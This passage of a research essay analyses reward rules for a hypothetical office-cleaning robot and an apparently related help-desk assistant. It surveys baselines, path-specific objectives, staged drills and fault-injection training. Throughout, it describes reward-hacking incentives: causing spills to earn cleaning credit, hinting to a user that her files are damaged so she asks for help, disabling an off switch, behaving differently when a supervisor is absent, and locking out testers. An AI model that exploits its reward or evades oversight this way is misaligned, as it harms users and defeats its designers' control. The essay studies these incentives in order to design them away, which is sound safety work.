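| Action | Robot's reward, Rule B | Robot's reward, Rule C | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | −0.02 | −0.02 | 1.000 |
| Leave | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.944 |
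| Make | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.720 |

A robot that could foresee accidents would clean only the spills that earn credit, but it would still average just 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.11 by making spills. Waiting until late afternoon to make one, which was worthwhile under Rule B, no longer helps, because if nothing has spilled by then, no accident was coming. The robot can earn credit only on days with a baseline spill, and on those days it just has to wait for the spill to happen.

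Rule C gives the robot a reason to neglect its own accidents. If it bumps into a cup at closing time, it earns nothing for cleaning up and loses 0.1 for trying, so it leaves the coffee on the carpet. The designer can avoid this by keeping Rule A, which rewards cleaning whoever caused the spill, and adding a bonus b only for cleaning spills that would have occurred anyway. Leaving the cups alone then earns 0.96 + 0.18b and making a spill earns 0.75 + 0.18b, so raising the bonus doesn't make pushing cups worthwhile. When the bonus applied to every cleaned spill, the robot began pushing cups at a bonus of about 0.29. The robot could still replace a likely accident on the carpet with an easily cleaned spill on the tiles, but this is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds 5.5.

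### What should the baseline be?

Most of what researchers know about baselines comes from work on side effects, the damage an agent does while pursuing its goal. To discourage side effects, researchers deduct reward when the state of the world differs from a baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines: the agent's starting state, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start, and the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing for just the last step. The third comes from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019).

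The starting state is a poor baseline wherever things change by themselves. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner. Under two of the three measures of change they tested, agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt, because the diner eating the sushi would have counted as a change from the starting state. Agents with either of the other baselines left the dish alone.

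Using inaction throughout as the baseline has a different drawback. In a second grid world, the agent earns reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so it counts as a change for as long as it stays intact. With most versions of the penalty, the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and put it back on the belt. The one-step baseline prevented this because it compares each action with inaction only once.

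A rule for credit needs something slightly different from a baseline, namely a verdict on whether the trigger was coming anyway. Three awkward cases show how the choices differ:

- At nine o'clock the robot slides a cup to the edge of a desk, and at noon a slamming door shakes it off.
- A colleague leaves her cup rocking on the edge of a desk, and the robot, which could easily steady it, does nothing.
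- A help-desk assistant spends the morning hinting that a user's files may be damaged, and at noon she asks it to check them.

| Trigger | Starting state | Nothing all day | Nothing for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | No credit | Credit | Credit |
| Cup moved hours earlier | No credit | No credit | Credit |
| Spill the robot could have prevented | No credit | Credit | Credit |
| Request after a morning of hints | No credit | No credit | Credit |

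If the baseline is the starting state, no response ever earns credit, because the day began without spills or requests. The one-step baseline has the opposite problem, since it gives credit even for triggers the agent caused. By noon the cup is already on the edge and the user is already worried, so the spill and the request would happen even if the agent did nothing for one more step.

Turner and colleagues recognized the problem of delayed effects. In their example, an agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. If it disables the switch in the first step, the penalty is only 1, because under the one-step comparison an agent that stayed idle in the first step could still disable it in the second. Comparing with an actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250 at the discount factor they use in their experiments. They propose simulating two cases, one where the agent acts now and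 then stays idle, and one where it is idle from the start. In the office, this would show at nine o'clock that moving the cup leads to a spill at noon.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that such simulations can still fail to make an agent prevent the delayed effects of its own actions. In the paper's example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the door is open, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The paper recommends running the baseline from the beginning of the episode instead.

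That recommendation suits the cup and the hints, but it is too strict for conversations. A user who gets a good answer often asks a follow-up question that she would not have asked if the assistant had stayed silent, so the assistant would earn no credit for answering it. A better baseline for a help desk might be an assistant that answers users' questions but volunteers nothing.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor default. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noted in 2018 that a one-step baseline would then not penalize the car for spilling coffee, since the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. The cleaning robot could exploit this by parking in a busy corridor, where people would trip over it and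 spill their coffee. Staying idle for one more step would not have prevented the spill.

The one-step comparison remains in use despite these problems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) adopts it so that the agent is not penalized repeatedly for one action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner and colleagues' penalty and adjusts its strength during operation, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deducts a multiple of the harm rate relative to either a fixed reference action or a baseline policy. A designer who applied this method in the office would have to count the spill itself as harm, because a spill that the robot cleans up counts as a benefit under Rule B's reward.

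### Spills the robot could have prevented

Neither inaction baseline solves the problem of the rocking cup. Under Rule C, a robot earns nothing if it steadies the cup and can expect 0.8 if it lets the cup fall, so it would let the cup fall even if steadying it took no effort. Compared with having a robot that guards the cups, the designer loses 0.28 each time this happens, or 0.056 a day on average, which is a fifth of the loss under Rule B.

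The designer could reward prevention too, by giving 1 whenever a spill was coming and the day ends without an uncleaned spill. Guarding then earns 0.18 and leaving earns 0.16. But these figures are Rule A's minus 0.8, which accounts for the days when no spill was coming, so the incentive to evade returns, and blocking the kitchen door earns as much as steadying cups.

A more careful baseline policy is more promising, though researchers disagree about whether a baseline should be careful. For Krakovna and colleagues in 2020, the baseline represents what happens by default, even if the outcome is bad, because its purpose is to filter out events the agent did not cause. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy, which seems better for deciding credit. Suppose the baseline robot steadies any cup it sees about to fall but never obstructs anybody. If the real robot sees a cup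 about to fall and ignores it, it earns no credit for the spill, because the spill would not have occurred in the baseline.

Under Rule C, this only removes the reward for letting the cup fall. Combined with Rule A and a bonus, it also gives the robot a reason to steady the cup, which earns 0.98, compared with 0.8 for letting it fall. If the bonus is at least about 0.22, unforeseeable accidents don't lower the robot's reward on average, so it has no reason to block the kitchen door. The baseline policy then reflects the designer's judgment about which kinds of prevention are legitimate, and it has the same gaps as a list of forbidden obstructions.

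### Taking the trigger out of the objective

A designer can change how the agent evaluates its actions instead of sorting triggers after they occur. The agent benefits from causing the trigger only if a causal path runs from its action, through the trigger, to its reward. Everitt and colleagues use this pattern to detect instrumental control incentives.

Everitt and colleagues' main example closely resembles the coaxed request. A recommender chooses posts that affect a user's opinions, which in turn affect what she clicks. If emotional users are easier to predict, the recommender might show posts that stir strong emotions. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. Similarly, a help desk could reward an answer only if a model of the user as she was before the conversation predicts that she would make the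 request.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of this kind runs through that outcome. Without the path, the robot may still knock over cups, but not in order to be rewarded for cleaning.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose an objective that gives an agent no credit for effects it produces through "delicate" parts of the world, though its actions can still change those parts. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent scores each action a by the return that would follow if it took a but the delicate part Z developed as it would have under a default action ā. It therefore maximizes the expected value of U(a, Z_ā) instead of U(a, Z_a). This extends the causal indifference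 described earlier to tasks with many steps.

If the spill is the delicate part and the default is to leave the cups alone, the robot evaluates every action as though the chance of a spill were 0.2.

| Action | Score, Rule A | Score, Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Leave | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Make | 0.91 | 0.11 |

The robot leaves the cups alone under both rules. It also has no reason to slide a cup to the edge at nine o'clock, because its score at nine does not count any effect on spills at noon. But nothing rewards it for preventing spills, so the designer still loses 0.056 a day.

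Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent hurrying to an ice-cream cone. The long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long one. If a random action pushes the person in, the second agent takes the short path. Likewise, a robot that knocked over a cup by accident would still clean up, which it might not do under Rule C.

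They also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating users' interests as delicate. They set the default by simulating a default policy, assuming a rule for how interests change, or freezing interests at their initial values. All three slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and the simulated policy did slightly better than the others. Freezing would work poorly in the office, because a robot that assumed the floor would stay clean would have no reason to maintain its mop.

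The drift continued, though, because even random recommendations changed users' interests. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to do harm by accident.

Suppose a shortcut between the desks saves the robot 0.01 but tips over a coffee cup 30% of the time. A robot that ignores its effect on spills will take the shortcut. Spills then occur on 44% of days, and the designer's value falls from 0.944 to about 0.877. An ordinary penalty for bumping into desks would help without restoring the incentive to cause spills.

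Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) uses the same principle to design agents. The agent learns a model of the world, plans in an altered copy of that model, and carries out the chosen action in the real world. To make the agent indifferent to something, the designer finds every path through it to the reward and deletes or reroutes the arrows on those paths. One of Holtman's agents has a stop button that does nothing in the altered copy, so the agent gains nothing directly by protecting itself from the button.

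Limiting credit this way can still leave the agent with indirect incentives to interfere with the trigger. Holtman imagines an agent that makes paperclips and could threaten people into helping. Its threats may work better if it first blocks their access to the button. In another of his examples, people update an agent's goals through a terminal. The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it might still take the terminal apart for scrap metal. He suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying scrap nearby.

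*MONA* (2025) instead has the agent optimize only the current step's reward plus an overseer's approval of the action, and proves that such an agent has no control incentive over later states or rewards. The robot would then gain nothing from causing a spill it could clean only later, unless the overseer approved of pushing the cup. But Krueger and colleagues' experiments showed that selection among many learners can bring back incentives that a short horizon was supposed to remove.

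### How accurate must the causal model be?

All these methods depend on knowing what the agent's actions cause. Suppose the designer's model wrongly predicts a spill on a fraction e of the days when none was coming. Under Rule C, making a spill then earns 0.03 + 0.72e, which exceeds the 0.16 for leaving once e is above 0.18. Rule C can therefore tolerate a fair number of random errors, but predictable errors are much more dangerous. If the model always predicts a spill on the day of the staff party, the robot can push a cup that day and expect 0.75, however accurate the model is otherwise.

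The designer needs evidence about what caused each spill, because knowing how often spills occur is not enough. For side-effect penalties, Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single counterfactual histories, because small disturbances can make two histories diverge completely. A designer might similarly give a reward of 0.2 for every cleaned spill, since that is the probability that a spill would have happened anyway. But this also reduces the reward for cleaning up genuine accidents. Leaving the cups alone then earns 0.2 × (0.18 − 0.1) = 0.016, while making a spill earns 0.18 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.03, so the robot pushes the cups again. To prevent this, the discount has to apply only to spills the robot made.

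Krakovna and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in the 2020 paper. If a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent should not interfere when the visitor is going to knock it over, and should not break the vase itself when the visitor isn't. This requires comparing the outcome with what this particular visitor was going to do. They prove that their method avoids interference in deterministic environments, but they don't know how to make such comparisons in practice outside simulators.

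Path-specific objectives face the same obstacle. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot measure the effects these objectives use. The robot can push the cup or leave it, but no trial can show what would happen if it pushed the cup and the coffee behaved as though the robot had left the cup alone. Designers also have to decide which variables belong in the causal diagram. They must then observe the delicate ones, which is hard when those include a user's beliefs.

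A simulator makes it much easier to tell whether the robot caused a spill. The designer can replay a day with the same random events, substitute the baseline policy and see whether a spill still occurs. Outside a simulator, she can be sure the robot did not cause a spill if she arranged it herself.

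## Can triggers be supplied from outside the agent?

A designer who wants to see the robot clean can arrange the spills herself. Suppose a member of staff pours water on the floor on a randomly chosen fifth of days, whatever the robot has been doing, and records each staged spill in a log that the robot can't read or change. Under Rule D, the robot earns 1 for cleaning a staged spill and nothing for cleaning any other spill. The designer can identify the staged spills from the log, so she doesn't need a causal model.

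If the staged spills are added to the usual accidents and look just like them, the robot has to clean every spill it did not make, losing 0.1 per attempt, to earn credit for the staged half. Leaving the cups alone earns 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14. A robot that pushes over a cup knows it will get no credit for cleaning that spill, so it leaves the coffee on the carpet and earns at most 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.11.

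| Action | Robot's reward, Rule B | Robot's reward, Rule D |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Leave | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Make | 0.75 | 0.11 |

Guarding ties with leaving because moving the cups takes exactly as much effort as the robot saves by having fewer accidents to clean up without pay. The size of the payment doesn't affect whether making a spill is worthwhile, because the robot would earn nothing for a spill it made itself even if the designer paid 100 for other spills.

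If a staged spill harms the carpet as much as an accidental one, the designer loses 0.056 a day by staging one on a fifth of days, compared with 0.28 under Rule B. She would lose less by spilling water on a test floor instead.

### Keeping the schedule out of the robot's hands

These figures assume the robot can't block, duplicate or imitate a staged spill. Under Rule D it has no reason to block one, since each is worth 0.8 to it. But if the designer deducted reward for staged spills left on the floor, the robot would gain by locking out the person who stages them.

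The robot could also try to attract more staged spills. If staff add two staged spills after every failure, a robot that deliberately ignores one puddle gives up 0.8 and gains 1.6. A fixed random schedule avoids this. Duplication is easier to prevent. A robot might split one puddle into two with its mop, but it gains nothing if each log entry earns credit only once.

If staff identify staged spills by their appearance instead of by the log, the robot might pass off its own spills as staged. If staff make this mistake with more than about 14% of the robot's own spills, the robot again benefits from making them.

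### Tests that stay out of the reward

Often the designer only wants to know whether the robot can clean, which she can learn without rewarding anything. She can run the forced-trigger tests that Bacchiani recommends and keep the results out of training. If accidents happen on 1% of days, it takes about 3,000 working days to see thirty, but staff can stage thirty in an afternoon. A robot that fails one time in ten would have only about a 4% chance of passing all thirty.

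Bacchiani also suggests preferring, or retraining toward, the policy that exercises the clause more, but this is riskier when the trigger is harmful. A developer who keeps whichever robot has cleaned the most spills in ordinary service may be keeping the one that causes spills by pushing cups, a selection effect like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Keeping the robot that does best on staged spills avoids this.

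A forced trigger must also occur when the rule applies. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) considers the rule that every request in the first five seconds must get an acknowledgment within ten seconds. A test whose only request arrives at second seven satisfies this rule vacuously, and according to the paper, there is no point in counting such a run as a useful test.

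Finding an input that sets off the trigger can be hard in a complicated system, so engineers use search programs. Falsification is the search for inputs that make a system violate its specification. The tool S-TaLiRo scores each simulated run by how close it came to a violation, then adjusts the inputs to bring the next run closer. When the specification requires a response to a trigger, the tool can waste many tests on runs in which the trigger never occurs. Vacuity-aware falsification therefore looks first for inputs that set off the trigger and then for a failed response.

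In *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report*, Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2017) tried this on a Toyota model of an engine's air-fuel controller. The trigger is a sudden opening or closing of the throttle. The controller must keep the air-fuel error within a tight bound from one to five seconds afterward. They ran each method 50 times, with up to 100 tests per run.

| Search method | Runs that found a fault, ordinary | Runs that found a fault, vacuity-aware |
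|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 7 | 9 |
| Simulated annealing | 9 | 29 |

Simulated annealing, which mostly moves toward better inputs but sometimes accepts worse ones, did much better when it looked for the trigger first. But when Dokhanchi and colleagues restricted it to a single throttle pulse that always set off the trigger, it found a fault in only 4 of 50 runs. They conclude that the hard part of this benchmark is making the response fail, which leaves it unclear why looking for the trigger first helped so much. The single pulse may also have excluded the inputs that expose the fault. If so, a tester who always stages the same kind of spill could miss faults for the same reason.

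The search program improves its score by causing triggers, which the cleaning robot should not do. Here the engineers want that behavior. The program is not the agent being tested, and the controller gains nothing when the throttle jumps. Such tools are still in use. Khandait (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026*, reports on a competition that runs them on seven simulated systems.

### Training on inserted faults

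An agent can also learn to respond from inserted triggers, and the clearest successes come from walking robots. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, trained a controller for a four-legged robot weighing 68 kg. In each simulated episode, the program chose one of twelve joints and weakened its motor from a random moment until the episode ended. The controller kept the real robot walking on flat ground after a knee motor lost all power. Because the robot earned nothing extra for coping with a fault, and faults made its ordinary task harder, it had a reason to respond well to them but no reason to cause them.

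The robot could influence one part of the schedule. When it walked well on a weakened joint, the program weakened that joint further the next time. An agent that optimized across episodes would have had a reason to limp, but this one optimized each episode separately.

Gravina and colleagues did not compare their controller with one trained without faults. Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *FT-WBC*, made a similar comparison for a robot dog carrying an arm. When a leg motor failed completely, their controller kept the simulated robot from falling in 80.8% of trials on average, while an earlier controller with no provision for faults did so in 29.4%. Inserting faults was not enough by itself to reach 80.8%, since the rate fell to 52.5% without the component that estimates which joint has failed.

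Training with inserted failures has also helped language models that call software tools. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) made 40% of tool calls fail or return corrupted data, up to a limit for each task. In some tasks it also blocked a tool throughout, so the model had to find another way or give up. After reinforcement learning on customer-service tasks, a small Qwen model completed 26.4% of new tasks with failures inserted, up from 20.1%, and did as well as before when nothing failed. The gains in two other domains were only 2.7 and 1.5 points.

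The model in this experiment could encounter more failures by making more calls, but it had no incentive to, since it was rewarded for completing the task and received less reward for long episodes. Chen and colleagues also decided against rewarding the model for giving up on impossible tasks, because it might then stop too early on possible ones. With such a reward, the model would have gained by acting as though a trigger had occurred.

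### Planted mistakes

The results are worse when the trigger is a language model's own mistake. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could learn, without reinforcement learning, to correct themselves by imitating corrections of planted errors. They used versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. A fifth of the worked solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They trained the models on the admission and the correction but not on the error, so the models did not learn to imitate the mistakes.

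Accuracy on multiplication was less than five points higher than after training on correct solutions alone. On Sudoku, it was about ten points higher for Qwen and Llama and no higher for Gemma. To find out why, Wu and colleagues gave the trained models partial solutions that ended in an error. Some errors were planted, and others came naturally from a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

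| Model and task | Planted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, Qwen corrected 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones. When a model flagged a mistake but failed to correct it, it usually repeated the same wrong step.

Wu and colleagues first suspected that checking a multiplication step is as hard as doing it, but the failure persisted on Sudoku, where checking a move is easy. They favor the explanation that planted errors differ from the errors a model makes in context. Individually, the planted errors were realistic, as 10,000 samples from the error-planting program exactly reproduced at least 95% of the natural multiplication errors. But the program chose steps at random, whereas a model errs where its own calculation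 is weak, and the same weakness probably leads it to accept the result.

That is awkward for the designer, because the outside schedule was supposed to replace the model as the source of mistakes, and the model is the most realistic source. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) uses the model's own mistakes. It turns each failed attempt at using a tool into a new exercise, adds feedback on what went wrong, and has the current model try several recoveries. This raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 points. As in Li and colleagues' method, a designer can then reward the recovery without also rewarding the original mistake.

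Wu and colleagues' models were very small, and imitation has worked better elsewhere. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) trained a model with 35 billion parameters to imitate 8,577 verified recoveries in tasks spanning several computer applications. On tasks it started from scratch, the model's success rate within three tries rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. The training also helped it with failures left by other agents, though it still struggled to recover fully when it took over late in a task.

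### When drills differ from real events

Under Rule D, the robot cleans up an accident only because it might be a drill. Trying to clean up a spill is worthwhile for the robot if more than 11% of the spills that look like it are staged, so with accidents on 20% of days, one drill every forty days would be enough. But if staff always use water for drills, the robot can learn that cleaning up coffee earns no reward. It then leaves every coffee spill on the carpet, which raises its reward from 0.14 to 0.16, while the designer loses 0.144 a day.

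Combining Rule A with a bonus is safer here too, this time with the bonus given only for staged spills. The robot then has a reason to clean up coffee even if it knows that nobody staged the spill. It also has no reason to lock out the staff if the bonus is at least about 0.22, the same minimum as before.

Trained agents do respond to differences in their surroundings that affect their reward. Bacchiani's audit includes Absent Supervisor, a grid world in which the agent risks punishment for a forbidden move only while a supervisor is present. A rule prohibits that move when the supervisor is absent. In all 50 runs, agents trained on the task reward alone obeyed the rule in only half of episodes. Those were presumably the episodes with the supervisor present, when the rule didn't apply and so couldn't be broken. Agents with a shaped reward for following the rule always obeyed it.

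Drills can also be too obvious. *PALADIN* (2025) built more than 50,000 training examples by inserting seven kinds of tool failure and having GPT-5 write the recoveries. If most of the failures in such a set produce an error message, a model can do well by reading the message. In 1,920 trials, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that whether agents noticed a fault depended on whether it produced an explicit error. A designer should therefore include faults that return plausible but wrong data, as Chen and colleagues did.

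Some hazards are too dangerous or expensive to stage faithfully. In *Saving the Limping*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wanted to test a real four-legged robot with a locked joint. Their 3D-printed brace could lock only the exposed lower joint of each leg, so for the other joints they restricted the robot's commands in software, which they acknowledge can differ from a real failure. A cheaper drill is often easier for the agent to tell from the real event, so the designer may have to choose between realism and safety.

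Frequent drills also make the trigger seem more common than it is. If accidents happen on 1% of days and staff stage spills on 20%, about 95% of the spills the robot sees are staged. It may learn to wait beside the mop cupboard when it should be delivering mail. Liu and colleagues warn that too much random variation in training can make a policy overcautious. One safeguard is to test the agent afterward with triggers at a more natural rate. When Chen and colleagues cut the failure rate from 40% of calls to 5%, their trained model still beat the original by at least nine points, though it was now also given notes on past failures.

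The designer could instead stage fewer spills and give a larger reward for each. With a reward of 10, the robot would clean even if only slightly more than 1% of spills were staged. But it would learn more slowly because rewards would be rare. A forged drill would also earn ten times as much, so making spills would become worthwhile again with only a tenth as many forgeries.
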